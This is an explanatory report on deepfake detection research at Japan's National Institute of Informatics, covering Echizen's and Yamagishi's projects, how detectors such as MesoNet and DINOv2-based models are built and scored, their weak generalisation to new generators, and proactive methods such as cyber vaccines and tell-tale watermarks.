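# Deepfake Detection and Fake-Media Research at Japan's National Institute of Informatics under Isao Echizen

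## Deepfakes, the laboratory and how detectors are scored

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks) so that it passes for genuine. The word blends "deep learning" and "fake". Because the same techniques have legitimate uses in entertainment and communication, researchers call everything AI produces this way "synthetic media" and use "fake media" for synthetic media used to deceive.

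The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a research institute in Tokyo, has one of the longer-running groups in deepfake detection. Isao Echizen leads it and works closely with the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi. The group published one of the first deepfake detectors in 2018, led a national research project on fake media from December 2020 to March 2026, and built SYNTHETIQ VISION, a detection system that companies license. The open question is how far the detectors' measured accuracy carries over to fakes from generators that did not exist when the detectors were trained.

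### Five kinds of face fake

Echizen (2024), in *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線*, a talk on countering fake media, divided fakes of the human face into five kinds:

1. Whole-face synthesis produces the face of a person who does not exist, either from random noise, as the program StyleGAN does, or from a written prompt, as Stable Diffusion does.
2. Attribute manipulation starts from a real person's picture and changes the hair, the skin colour or the expression.
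3. Reenactment transfers an attacker's facial expressions onto the target, so that the target's face moves in step with the attacker's.
4. Lip-sync manipulation combines a recording or a text with pictures of the target and yields a video in which the target speaks those words.
5. A face swap replaces the face in existing footage with somebody else's.

A face swap or lip-sync leaves most of the frame as the camera recorded it, so a detector can look for a mismatch between the face and its surroundings. That comparison may not be possible when a generator produced the whole face image.

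### The face swap of 2017

"Deepfake" originally referred to one technique of the fifth kind. The technique appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for putting other people's faces into pornographic videos, and a small community soon turned it into an easy-to-use application called FakeApp. No academic publication had described the method, so *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the NII group's first detector, included a description.

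The building block is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximate picture from that list. Training compares the rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference.

To swap person A's face for person B's, the forger collects aligned face pictures of both people and trains two autoencoders, one on each collection. The trick is that the two share a single encoder, E, while each keeps its own decoder, D_A or D_B. Training therefore pushes down two reconstruction errors at once:

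‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ for pictures x of A, and ‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ for pictures x of B.

Because both people share the encoder, it tends to record what their pictures have in common, namely lighting, head position and expression. Each decoder supplies what is constant about one person, such as the shape of the features. After training, the forger takes a frame x of A and computes D_B(E(x)), which gives B's face with A's expression and lighting. The forger repeats this for every frame, first cutting out and aligning the face, then merging the new one back in. Training took several days on conventional processors, and the trained model worked only for that pair of faces.

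The method had visible faults. When something covered part of the face, the program could leave the frame unchanged or produce a doubled outline, though Afchar and colleagues expected better networks to remove these errors. Blur was a more fundamental problem. A face picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours holds 12,288 numbers, and the encoder reduced them to 1,024, a twelfth as many, which lost fine detail. A longer list would have kept more detail, but it would also have passed the shape of A's face to the decoder, and the output would have started to look like A again.

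The first detector got much of its evidence from the contrast between that smooth face and the sharper background. This was a good clue for the fakes of 2018, but it came from a bottleneck in one generator design, and a generator built differently may not produce it.

### What the fakes have been used for

The damage from deepfakes is easiest to measure in fraud. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious but put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, Prakash (2024) reports in Fortune's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*.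 According to police, everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, and the fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

Echizen also lists older cases: a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a company executive's voice to obtain money, and a 2022 video in which a fake President of Ukraine called for surrender to Russia. The voice matters as much as the face in several of the cases he lists, and NII has a specialist in voices and one in faces.

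### The people and their projects

Echizen worked on protecting digital content before he turned to deepfakes. He was at Hitachi's systems development laboratory from 1997 to 2007 and then moved to NII. He has developed and commercialised digital watermarks for images, which are hidden marks that help to show where a picture came from or whether someone has altered it. The earlier projects that NII's *Echizen Laboratory* describes include work on the "analog hole", the problem that encryption protects a film or a document only until it appears on a screen, where anyone can photograph it. Much of that research concerned copying and tampering by people with ordinary equipment, and deepfakes later added a new source of tampering.

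Yamagishi first spent about ten years improving synthetic speech. In *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策* (Yamagishi, 2025), a lecture on countering the misuse of voice cloning, he recounts his doctorate on speech synthesis in Tokyo and his later work at the University of Edinburgh, where he helped automate voice cloning and cloned a thousand people's voices. There, between 2011 and 2013, he noticed that such clones could be used for attacks. He joined NII in 2013 and turned to the security and privacy of speech.

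Until 2016, according to NII (2025), research on forged human traits dealt mainly with copied fingerprints and veins, or with printed photographs held up to a face-recognition camera. That year Noboru Babaguchi, now at Fukui University of Technology, began a project with Echizen and Yamagishi on "media clones", their name for AI-made media that closely resemble the real thing. The face-swap script appeared a year later. The three shared a science and technology prize from Japan's education minister in 2025 for the research that followed, and Echizen received the Ichimura Prize in Science in 2026 (NII, *Professor Isao Echizen receives the 58th Ichimura Prize in Science*).

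Most of the later funding came from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. Its CREST programme pays for team research, and its A-STEP programme helped this group turn findings into usable software. Most of the sequence comes from JST's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025) and IEICE's *Pioneering research and social implementation to prevent the spread of fake media*, an award citation from Japan's society of electronics and communication engineers. Fiscal years (FY) in Japan begin in April.

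| Period | Project | Leader | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | Media Clone | Babaguchi | Preventing the creation and spread of lifelike fakes |
| FY2018–2023 | VoicePersonae (CREST) | Yamagishi | Cloning and protecting the identity of a voice |
| December 2020 – March 2026 | CREST FakeMedia | Echizen | Countering fake media and supporting people's decisions |
| 2021 | A-STEP tryout grant | Echizen | Turning face-video detection into usable software |
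| From April 2024 | Personalia (JST acceleration grant) | Yamagishi | Moving countermeasures from the laboratory into companies |
| FY2024–2029 | SYNTHETIQ X (JST K Program) | Echizen | Shared datasets and models for fake information |

VoicePersonae was a joint project with the University of Avignon and the Eurecom institute in France. Its researchers competed as attackers, who improved synthetic voices, and defenders, who improved the protection against them. This arrangement suits the problem because detectors learn from examples of fakes, and a team that can make good ones doesn't have to rely on fakes made by criminals.

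On 1 July 2021 NII announced a permanent centre for this research, the Global Research Center for Synthetic Media, with Echizen as director and Yamagishi as deputy. The announcement, *AI動画・音声を研究するシンセティックメディア国際研究センターを新設* (2021), cites the importance of the two CREST projects as the reason. The centre's brief covers making synthetic media as well as detecting harmful kinds. Benign uses listed in the announcement include virtual avatars and a synthetic voice for rakugo, Japan's traditional comic storytelling.

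SYNTHETIQ X, the newest project, belongs to a programme for technologies that the government considers important to economic security. JST announced its selection in *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（Ｋ Ｐｒｏｇｒａｍ）における新規採択課題の決定について* (2024). The plan is to cover images, video, sound, text and combinations of these, and to assemble real and fake examples together with models for attack and defence. NII's *SYNTHETIQ X* adds the more ambitious goal of a detector that reports how a fake was made, as well as whether AI made it. The project also aims at prevention, for instance by stopping third parties from harvesting someone's pictures or altering them with AI.

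### How a detector is scored

A detector takes in a picture, a video or a recording and returns a score. In the example below, a higher score means the item is more likely to be synthetic. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector labels every item that scores at or above it as fake. A missed fake is a synthetic item that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a genuine item that scores at or above it. Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector labels correctly.

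Suppose a detector gives ten genuine clips the scores 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.71, and ten fakes the scores 0.31, 0.49, 0.62, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. Moving the threshold changes the errors as follows.

| Threshold | Fakes missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.73 | 3 | 0 | 85% |

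Each row shows the same detector at a different setting. The first two settings are equally accurate, but the first catches every fake and wrongly flags four genuine clips, while the second misses two fakes. The most accurate setting misses the most fakes. A bank that checks new customers by video might well prefer the first row and have staff review the false alarms. A website that removes clips automatically might prefer the last row.

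Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate (EER), which spares them from having to agree on a threshold. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine items flagged, so lower is better. In the example, the two shares are equal at a threshold of 0.50, and the EER is 20%. In this report, a "false alarm" is a genuine item flagged as fake. In his work on speech, Yamagishi follows the convention of voice authentication, where a "false alarm" is a fake that the system accepts as real. The EER is the same under both conventions because swapping the names of the two error rates doesn't change where they are equal.

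An EER can also measure how dangerous a fake is. Yamagishi describes an attack with synthetic voices on a speaker-verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Here, a higher EER means that the clones are closer to the real speaker. With one synthesis program, the EER reached about 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so the system tended to rate the clones as more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings.

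Published accuracy figures often combine the two kinds of error, but Afchar and colleagues reported results for forged and real faces separately. On single frames, the better of their two networks recognised 93.4% of forged faces and 90.0% of real ones, so it missed 6.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the real faces. Their overall accuracy of 91.7% matches the plain average of the two rates. Weighting by the 2,889 forged and 4,259 real faces in the test gives about 91.4%. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter in a test where one class heavily outnumbered the other.

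Outside the laboratory, the classes are usually that lopsided. If the example detector, at its middle setting, is given 10,000 clips of which ten are fake, it finds eight of the fakes but also flags 1,998 genuine clips, so only about one flagged clip in 250 is fake. A program that labels every clip genuine would find no fakes, yet its accuracy would be 99.9%. Accuracy and EER measured on a balanced test don't show these effects of class imbalance.

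Speech researchers have a measure that does account for rarity, as well as the seriousness of each error. The tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, scores a deepfake detector and a speaker-verification system working together. In the form Yamagishi gives, it is the sum of CᵢπᵢPᵢ over every type of error i, where Cᵢ is the cost of that error, πᵢ is how common the situation behind it is, and Pᵢ is how often the systems make the error in that situation. The difficulty is then in choosing the costs and frequencies, which depend on who is using the system and against whom.

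Even a well-chosen measure describes only how one detector performs on one set of test items. Yamagishi reports that an older kind of speech detector, which relied on hand-designed measurements of sound frequencies, had an EER of 3.03% on clean recordings, which included synthesis methods absent from its training data. On three sets of compressed recordings, its EER ranged from 12.59% to 31.21%. One set was a compressed version of the clean recordings, so compression alone raised the error at least fourfold. The other two added speech from more voice-conversion programs that were also absent from the training data.

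Detectors that reused large models pre-trained on natural speech stayed below 12% on all four sets. Yamagishi does not claim to know exactly why, but he suggests that exposure to so much natural speech gives the detector a clearer boundary around what is genuine. He points out that plenty of genuine speech is already available, while nobody can collect the output of every future generator in advance.

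## How the laboratory's face detectors work

### MesoNet, a small network for compressed video

MesoNet, the 2018 detector, is now mainly of historical interest. Afchar and colleagues designed it to analyse faces at a "mesoscopic" scale, between fine pixel noise and the whole face, where the evidence is something like the sharpness of an eye or the texture of a cheek. Older forensic methods analysed pixel noise, but video compression destroys most of it. Judging the face as a whole is also unreliable, because people struggle to tell forged faces from real ones. A network with few layers suits the mesoscopic scale because its features describe patches of the face.

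The program finds the face in a video frame, crops and aligns it, and scales it to 256 by 256 pixels. The basic version, Meso-4, then passes the picture through four stages. Each stage starts with a convolution, in which small grids of weights slide across the picture and produce maps of where particular patterns occur. Pooling shrinks the maps by keeping one value from each small neighbourhood. After the fourth stage, 16 maps of 8 by 8 numbers remain. A hidden layer combines these 1,024 numbers, and a final unit turns the result into one score.

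Meso-4 has only 27,977 trainable parameters, so training it took just a few hours on an ordinary computer. The group started with more complex networks and simplified them as long as the results did not get worse. A variant called MesoInception-4 replaces the first two convolutional layers with modules that run several convolutions of different widths in parallel, which raises the number of parameters to 28,615.

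No collection of deepfake videos existed at the time, so the group downloaded 175 forged clips from the internet and added real faces of similar quality. On this set, averaging the frame scores over each video raised MesoInception-4's accuracy from 91.7% to 98.4%. Afchar and colleagues were cautious about the gain because frames from one video are too alike to count as independent tests. In practice, averaging helps because most frames in a clip are sharp and steady and outweigh the blurred ones.

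Compression still lowered accuracy at the middle scale. On fakes from Face2Face, a reenactment program that doesn't use deep learning, MesoInception-4's accuracy on single frames was 96.8% without loss of quality, 93.4% under light compression and 81.3% under strong compression. The simpler Meso-4 did slightly better under strong compression, at 83.2%. The group also found that one trained network couldn't deal efficiently with both face swaps and Face2Face, so it trained the same design separately for each. This was an early sign that a detector trained on one generator's fakes may not work on another's.

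### Capsules, outlines and pictures with several faces

In Capsule-Forensics (2019), the laboratory's Huy H. Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen used features from VGG-19, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, instead of training the whole detector from scratch as before. The detector passes these features to a "capsule network". Echizen explains that an ordinary convolutional network can recognise a feature from different viewpoints but keeps little information about where features lie relative to one another. A capsule network contains several small networks, called capsules, each of which learns one kind of trace, such as irregular noise. The output depends on how far the capsules agree.

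Another network from 2019 added the ability to outline the altered region while classifying the face, which is why its designers call it multi-task. The shape of the outline can also suggest which method was used. The original deepfake program leaves a rectangular region, Face2Face a smooth one, and a program called FaceSwap a polygon. An investigator can check the outline against the picture, which isn't possible with a score alone. Echizen notes that this work later won a five-year impact award.

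Capsule-Forensics worked on cropped faces. The OpenForensics dataset was made for a harder task, in which a detector has to find and outline the forged faces in pictures that show several people and were taken in uncontrolled settings. Trung-Nghia Le and three NII colleagues presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, and Echizen lists their paper among the main CREST FakeMedia papers of fiscal 2021.

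### Borrowing a large vision transformer

A detector's backbone is the pre-trained model that supplies its features, as VGG-19 did. For years, most backbones in this field were convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs. Researchers hesitated to use large vision transformers because models this large might just memorise a modest collection of fakes. In *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection*, Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2024) tested this concern. Echizen counts the study among the CREST project's main results for 2024.

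A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a "class token", which belongs to no patch and gathers a summary of the picture. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, every token takes in information from the others, and weights called attention set how much it takes from each.

The study concentrated on transformers with self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels. This pre-training was unrelated to deepfakes. One of the models, the masked autoencoder (MAE), learned by rebuilding hidden patches of images. Another, Meta's DINOv2, learned to produce consistent descriptions of different crops of the same image.

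To turn a backbone B into a detector, the group added a small network F on top. The detector labels an image I as follows:

fake if σ(F(B(I))) ≥ τ, and real otherwise.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Depending on the experiment, the group set τ to either 0.5 or the value that gave the equal error rate (EER) on separate validation images.

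It compared two ways of using the backbone. With a frozen backbone, B stays exactly as it came. The detector takes the features φᵢ from each of the last few blocks, passes them through small adaptors Aᵢ, and gives the combined result to a simple classifier C:

F(B(I)) = C(Σ Aᵢ(φᵢ)).

The sum sign stands for any way of merging the features, and joining them end to end worked best. With fine-tuning, the classifier takes the backbone's output directly, giving C(B(I)). Training also adjusts the last k blocks, so the features can change to suit the task.

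The training set contained 100,000 images, 44,037 real and 55,963 fake. The fakes came from collections of manipulated videos and from six generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators. The test set contained another 21,000 images from the same kinds of sources. All the transformers compared were "large" versions, which for DINOv2 means about 300 million parameters and 24 blocks.

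| Backbone | Pre-training images | EER, frozen | EER, last block tuned | EER, best number of blocks tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (convolutional) | 14 million, labelled | 21.71% | 15.05% | – |
| DeiT III (transformer) | 14 million, labelled | 19.77% | 17.21% | – |
| EVA-CLIP (transformer) | 2 billion, with captions | 16.51% | 11.77% | – |
| MAE (transformer) | 1.3 million, unlabelled | 11.90% | 10.34% | 6.88% (15 blocks) |
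| DINOv2 (transformer) | 142 million, unlabelled | 11.98% | 11.32% | 5.63% (11 blocks) |

The gain seems to come from how the models were pre-trained rather than from the transformer architecture. DeiT III has essentially the same architecture as the two self-supervised models, yet with one block tuned it did worse than the convolutional network. The number of pre-training images doesn't explain the gap, since MAE learned from less than a tenth as many as DeiT III.

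The frozen DINOv2 model had an EER of 22.43% with only the class token from its final block. Adding the tokens for all the patches cut this to 14.00%. The improvement makes sense if the traces of forgery are small and local, because a summary of the whole picture would lose many of them.

If too few blocks are tuned, the model can't adapt enough to the new task, but if too many are tuned, it starts to memorise the training images. For DINOv2 the best number was 11, a little under half of the total. The best model's overall figure did not reflect its high false-alarm rate on a Google collection of deepfake videos. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 99.6% of the fakes in that collection but recognised only 67.5% of the genuine faces.

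In a separate report for fiscal 2024, Echizen gives lower EERs of 4% for DINOv2 and 7% for EVA-CLIP. He describes EVA-CLIP as a conventional convolutional network, but it is a transformer, so the results are weak evidence of how transformers compare with convolutional networks.

### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

All of these results concern fakes from familiar sources. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the detectors on 900 real images and 3,600 fakes from four programs that were absent from the training data. The best DINOv2 detector's EER rose from 5.63% to 27.61%. The other models did worse, with EERs of 37.56% for MAE with 15 tuned blocks and 39.58% for EfficientNetV2 with its last block tuned. Tuning more of DINOv2 helped with unfamiliar fakes, since its EER was 36.28% with only one block tuned.

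The study attributes DINOv2's lead over MAE to pre-training on images that its designers had varied much more heavily. This explanation is plausible but untested. DINOv2 also learned from about a hundred times as many images, which could account for some of the difference.

The paper describes the four unfamiliar programs as diffusion-based, meaning that they build a picture by removing random noise step by step. Only two of them, Repaint-P2 and Repaint-LDM, work this way. The other two, LaMa and Pluralistic, fill in missing parts of a picture by other means. The best detector caught a smaller share of the diffusion fakes. It caught 73.2% of those from Repaint-LDM and 53.2% of those from Repaint-P2, or about 63% overall, compared with 93.0% from LaMa and 74.6% from Pluralistic. It also wrongly flagged nearly 30% of the real images.

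Even these rates depend on a well-chosen threshold, which the group reset using validation images from the unfamiliar dataset. An operator dealing with a brand-new generator has no such images.

The group used attention maps to look for the cause of the misses. In the final block, the class token gives more weight to some patches than to others. Averaging these weights and overlaying them on the image shows which regions contribute to the decision. After fine-tuning, attention was concentrated on the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, although the training labels only marked images as real or fake and did not indicate where a face had been altered. The original DINOv2 did not have this focus.

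This suggests how a fake with altered hair can escape detection. If the face is genuine and the class token takes little information from the patches that contain hair, the altered patches hardly affect the score. Nguyen and colleagues explain the missed Repaint-LDM fakes this way. This explanation may well be right for individual pictures, but it can't be the main reason for the weak results, because the detector caught nearly three-quarters of the Repaint-LDM fakes and did much worse on Repaint-P2. An attention map also shows only where information came from. To show that those patches decided the outcome, the group would have had to change them and see whether the score changed.

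### Learning what genuine images look like

One way to detect fakes from new generators is to learn as much as possible about genuine images. DataGrid, a Japanese company that makes generative AI, worked on detection with NII in a project for Japan's communications ministry. Its report, DataGrid (2025), applies Yamagishi's reasoning about speech to faces. If a model has accurately learned the boundary of genuine images, a fake should fall outside it regardless of where the fake came from. The project used DINOv2 for this.

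The detectors follow this idea only in part. DINOv2 provides a detailed description of ordinary pictures, but the classifier on top learns from labelled fakes, which influence where it sets the boundary between real and fake. The 27.61% EER is evidence that this boundary is not tight enough.

In independent tests, older detectors performed poorly on recent deepfakes. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, ran ten detectors on five-second silent clips from recent face-animation and face-swap programs. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing gives 50%. Meso-4 averaged 49.7%, and at its set threshold it labelled every clip fake. MesoInception-4 averaged 62.0% and Capsule-Forensics 66.6%. The best of the ten, a 2023 detector called UCF, reached only 72.5%.

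Human viewers reached 93.1%, which seems to conflict with MesoNet's premise that people are poor judges of faces. However, that score averages many people's ratings of each clip, which cancels out some individual mistakes. The test was also small, with 20 fake videos per category, each at two resolutions, so minor differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better.

The type of generator alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a fake is to detect. Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion fakes are inherently harder to detect than GAN fakes, but their results are mixed. AniFaceDiff, a diffusion program, was the hardest category, with most detectors performing close to chance. FADM, another diffusion program, was the easiest on average, and Capsule-Forensics reached 83.9% on it.

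None of the ten detectors used DINOv2 or a similar self-supervised backbone, so the study doesn't test the newer strategy directly. The nearest independent evidence concerns images in general rather than faces. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles detectors' results on shared benchmarks. UnivFD, a 2023 detector, uses CLIP, a large encoder trained on pictures and their captions. On images from 13 unfamiliar generators, UnivFD was 77.2% accurate, compared with 66.8% for CNNSpot, a convolutional detector from 2020. The gap was wider when the subject matter was unfamiliar, at 71.2% against 50.4%.

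So a large pre-trained encoder seems to help, but it isn't the only effective approach and doesn't protect against everything. CoDA, a compact convolutional network from 2026, reached 91.0% on the same unfamiliar generators by analysing colour. UnivFD reached only 36.2% on re-digitised images, which have been captured a second time, for example by photographing a screen. Jia and colleagues warn that a large encoder can also replace one shortcut with another if the subject or style of the training pictures happens to predict which ones are fake.

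Echizen's group has measured a shortcut of this kind in a face detector. In a report for fiscal 2025, Echizen describes a small convolutional detector that was 95.2% accurate on its original dataset and 52.3% accurate on another. The group extracted 16 interpretable features, including frequency content, facial landmarks and demographic information, and used causal analysis with interventions to find what drove the detector's predictions. The detector had relied on the type of compression and other marks of the dataset rather than learning the traces of manipulation. A person's race also affected the prediction indirectly, through the dataset. This wasn't a DINOv2 model, but any detector runs the same risk if its real and fake training images come from different sources.

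### Retraining on selected new fakes

The other response is to keep updating the detector. Yamagishi considers this unavoidable for speech, because the operators of any model, however robust, eventually have to rebuild the dataset and retrain. But a detector trained only on the latest fakes tends to lose its ability to catch older ones, and adding every new image makes the training set large and lopsided.

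In *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*, Furuhashi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025) used the detector's own uncertainty to choose which images to add to its training data. They started with a convolutional detector and the ForgeryNet dataset, which provided 163,200 real faces and as many fakes made with 15 methods. They then assembled a pool of 400,000 further images, half of them fake, from sources that included older face swaps and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

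The detector scores every image in the pool for confidence. If a and b are its raw outputs for "real" and "fake", the confidence is

c = log(e^a + e^b).

An image with outputs of 6 and −2 gets a confidence of about 6.0 because one class fits it well, while an image with outputs of 0.5 and 0.3 gets about 1.1 because neither class does. (The paper's printed formula has a minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, but the text is clear that the program should pick the least certain images.) The program moves the 10,000 least certain images into the training set, briefly retrains the detector on both old and new images, and repeats the process with the updated detector.

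Before any updates, the detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.1% on ForgeryNet and 22.5% on a test set that mixed all the sources. After it had trained on 15% of the pool, or about 60,000 images, its EER on the mixed set was just under 2.5%. Each training pass took 1,303 seconds on the selected images, compared with 2,798 seconds on the whole pool.

Random selection also worked well, and was slightly better in the first two rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to having balanced the pool in advance, whereas fakes in circulation are not balanced. The program's choices look sensible. It picked many Stable Diffusion images early on, and few from a Korean dataset whose fakes the detector could probably handle already.

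The improvement is large, but the test images came from the same datasets as the pool. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn to spot a generator's fakes once its operators have labelled examples, but it did not test whether the detector would also spot fakes from the next generator. Some of the gain could also come from shortcuts. For example, the real images paired with the Stable Diffusion fakes came from FFHQ, a separate collection of photographs, so the detector might have learned to tell the two sources apart. Furuhashi and colleagues left tests on other kinds of data, and on fakes circulating online, for later work.

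Echizen also points out that retraining a detector on new methods while preserving its accuracy on old ones is expensive, and that publishing the training data or benchmarks could help forgers design fakes that evade it. Detectors may also need frequent retraining. DataGrid reported that new generators kept appearing during its project, which ran for less than a year, and that detection accuracy had already fallen on some of them.

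## The CREST project: tracing fakes, restoring originals and studying their spread

The detectors described so far classify media as real or fake, and their accuracy falls when a new generator appears. CREST FakeMedia, the project behind several of them, had a broader purpose. NII says it was meant to deal with the threats from AI-made fake media and to develop technology that supports communication and decision-making. The project's full title includes the term "infodemics", which means floods of unreliable information that cause fear and confusion.

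### Why a verdict was not enough

Echizen gives the example of people using telephoto lenses during the COVID-19 pandemic to make places look more crowded than they were. Such photographs are genuine, so even a perfect deepfake detector would pass them, but they would still mislead viewers.

Deepfake detectors deal mainly with media clones, but Echizen distinguishes two other types of fake media. Propaganda is media deliberately edited to sway public opinion, and adversarial examples are media altered so that an AI system misreads them.

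The project therefore aimed for detectors that also identify the type of fake. It added "detoxification", removing the harmful part of an item so that people can still watch it and developers can still train AI on it. It also set out to help people make decisions during an infodemic and to generate sophisticated fakes for research.

Three groups divided the work, according to Echizen's report for fiscal 2021. His own group at NII handled detection and detoxification. Babaguchi's group, then at Osaka University, generated fakes and worked on detoxification. Kazutoshi Sasahara's group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology studied the spread of false information and ways to support decisions. The budget for the whole term was 321 million yen. The project produced 49 journal papers and 123 conference papers, according to JST's review of February 2025.

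Some of the work developed attacks, such as the "master face", a synthetic face that a program keeps adjusting until it resembles many of the people enrolled in a face-recognition system. One picture may then pass for several of them. Echizen notes that fake-face detectors can catch these pictures.

In October 2023 a JST panel reviewed the project at its midpoint. The panel praised the papers, the public benchmarks and the licensing of the detection software, and asked the three groups to work together more closely as they put their results into use.

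### What each method needs beforehand

Three of the project's methods do more than classify media. They all depend on a signal hidden in advance, so unlike detectors, they can't be used to investigate an arbitrary picture found online.

| Method | Preparation | Output | Use on an arbitrary online image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | Real-or-fake score | Yes |
| Cyber vaccine | The owner treats the image before publishing it | An approximation of the original face | No |
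| Tell-tale watermarks | The owner marks the image before anyone edits it | The edited region and estimates of other edits | No |
| Retrosynthesis | A generation service treats each customer's input | The input image, and whether the service made the output | Only to check whether that service made it |

The cyber vaccine paper acknowledges the CREST FakeMedia grant. The two later papers acknowledge both that grant and the SYNTHETIQ X grant, so they cannot be credited to either project alone.

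### Recovering a face after a swap

*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide information about a person's face in the rest of the picture. The software crops a portrait, scales it to 64 by 64 pixels and marks the outline of the face. A neural network called the vaccinator then makes slight changes only outside that outline. If someone later swaps the face, a second network, the neutraliser, deletes the whole face region and rebuilds the original face from what surrounds it.

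The team trained both networks together to reduce the sum of three errors:

L = L_imp + L_rev + L_val.

L_imp measures how much the treatment changes the picture, and L_rev measures how far the restored picture is from the original. L_val is lowest when the neutraliser leaves the face blank in an untreated picture. This safeguard is useful because a network that always filled the gap could generate a convincing face that a viewer might mistake for the real one.

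Training didn't require deepfakes. The team erased the face instead, reasoning that a method that could handle this could handle many lesser alterations. Since the neutraliser ignores the face in the image it receives, it shouldn't matter which generator made that face, as long as the generator left the surroundings intact. The method therefore avoids much of the trouble detectors have with unfamiliar generators, but only for images that someone treated before they were faked.

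The experiments used FaceForensics++, a collection of a thousand video clips. On 200 test samples, a face-recognition network gave the restored faces an average similarity to the originals of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A version without the vaccinator, which had to reconstruct the face from untreated surroundings, scored 0.57. The treatment was hard to see. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer two images are, averaged above 40 decibels for treated videos and above 35 for restored ones, compared with 30 to 50 for ordinary lossy compression.

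For real deepfake programs, the evidence consists largely of example pictures. Chang and colleagues restored faces well after swaps by the original autoencoder method, apart from some wrong skin tones and make-up colours. Results were worse for SimSwap, a program that can alter pixels outside the marked face, with errors most visible around the edge of the face and the eyebrows. With X2Face, a reenactment program, restoration worked after small changes of pose but failed after large ones, in which the program redraws much of the area that holds the hidden information.

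Extreme blur or a large shift in hue also made restoration fail abruptly. The tests did not include compression, a serious gap for pictures shared online. A generator that redraws the entire image would presumably destroy the hidden information.

### Watermarks that change with the picture

A restored face shows what a picture used to look like, but an investigator may also want to know how someone altered it. Conventional watermarks are of limited help because robust ones survive editing and identify the source, while fragile ones break and reveal only that an edit took place. In *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics*, Chang and Echizen (2025) designed watermarks that change in the same way as the picture.

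An encoder network hides three patterns in the image. The first is a blank canvas, which shows where someone has replaced content. The second is a colour wheel, which responds to changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The third is a pattern of crossing waves, which responds to rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. If someone rotates the marked image by ten degrees, a decoder network should extract a wave pattern that has also turned by ten degrees.

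The program knows the original pattern w, so it can look for the edits f that best explain the extracted pattern ŵ:

f̂ = argmin over f of ‖f(w) − ŵ‖₁.

The double bars stand for the total difference between the two patterns. For the geometric edits, the program tries all 24 orders of the four operations and adjusts the amount of each over up to 100 rounds. It then does the same for the colour edits, allowing for the geometry it has estimated. It doesn't need to search for replaced content, because the extracted canvas is already a map of it.

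Chang and Echizen tested the system on everyday photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, using Stable Diffusion to fill in random regions. The system's map of the edited regions was only moderately accurate. Its overlap with the true regions (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged between 0.6 and 0.7.

Geometric estimates were much better. When the only other edit was a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, the average error was about 2.8 degrees. Hue estimates were also good, but those for contrast and saturation were poor. Contrast varied between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original, and the average error was 0.146. If the test values were spread evenly over that range, always estimating "no change" would give an average error of only 0.125.

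The system can also detect synthetic images by flagging any image whose canvas shows changes to more than 5% of the area. On 200 real and 200 partly synthetic images, it was over 90% accurate in every condition. Most of the six ordinary detectors in the comparison, which included CNNSpot and UnivFD, were about 40 to 60% accurate. Chang and Echizen acknowledge that their system had the advantage of marking the images before they were edited, while the other detectors had no such preparation.

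The result is still encouraging for generalisation. The team trained the networks on regions filled with distorted pieces of the same picture, because running a generator at every training step would have been too slow. The accuracy carried over to Stable Diffusion, which was not used in training, although that is only one generator.

The program's main limitation is that it assumes content changes come first, then colour, then geometry, so it can't reconstruct an editing history that goes back and forth between them. Search time also grows exponentially with the number of edit types considered.

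### Running the generator again

In *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the company that runs the generator prepares each uploaded image for later recovery. A customer uploads an image, such as a sketch, and the service turns it into another picture. Before generation, an encoder E makes faint changes to the upload. The generator G stays unchanged, and a decoder D learns to recover the upload from the finished picture.

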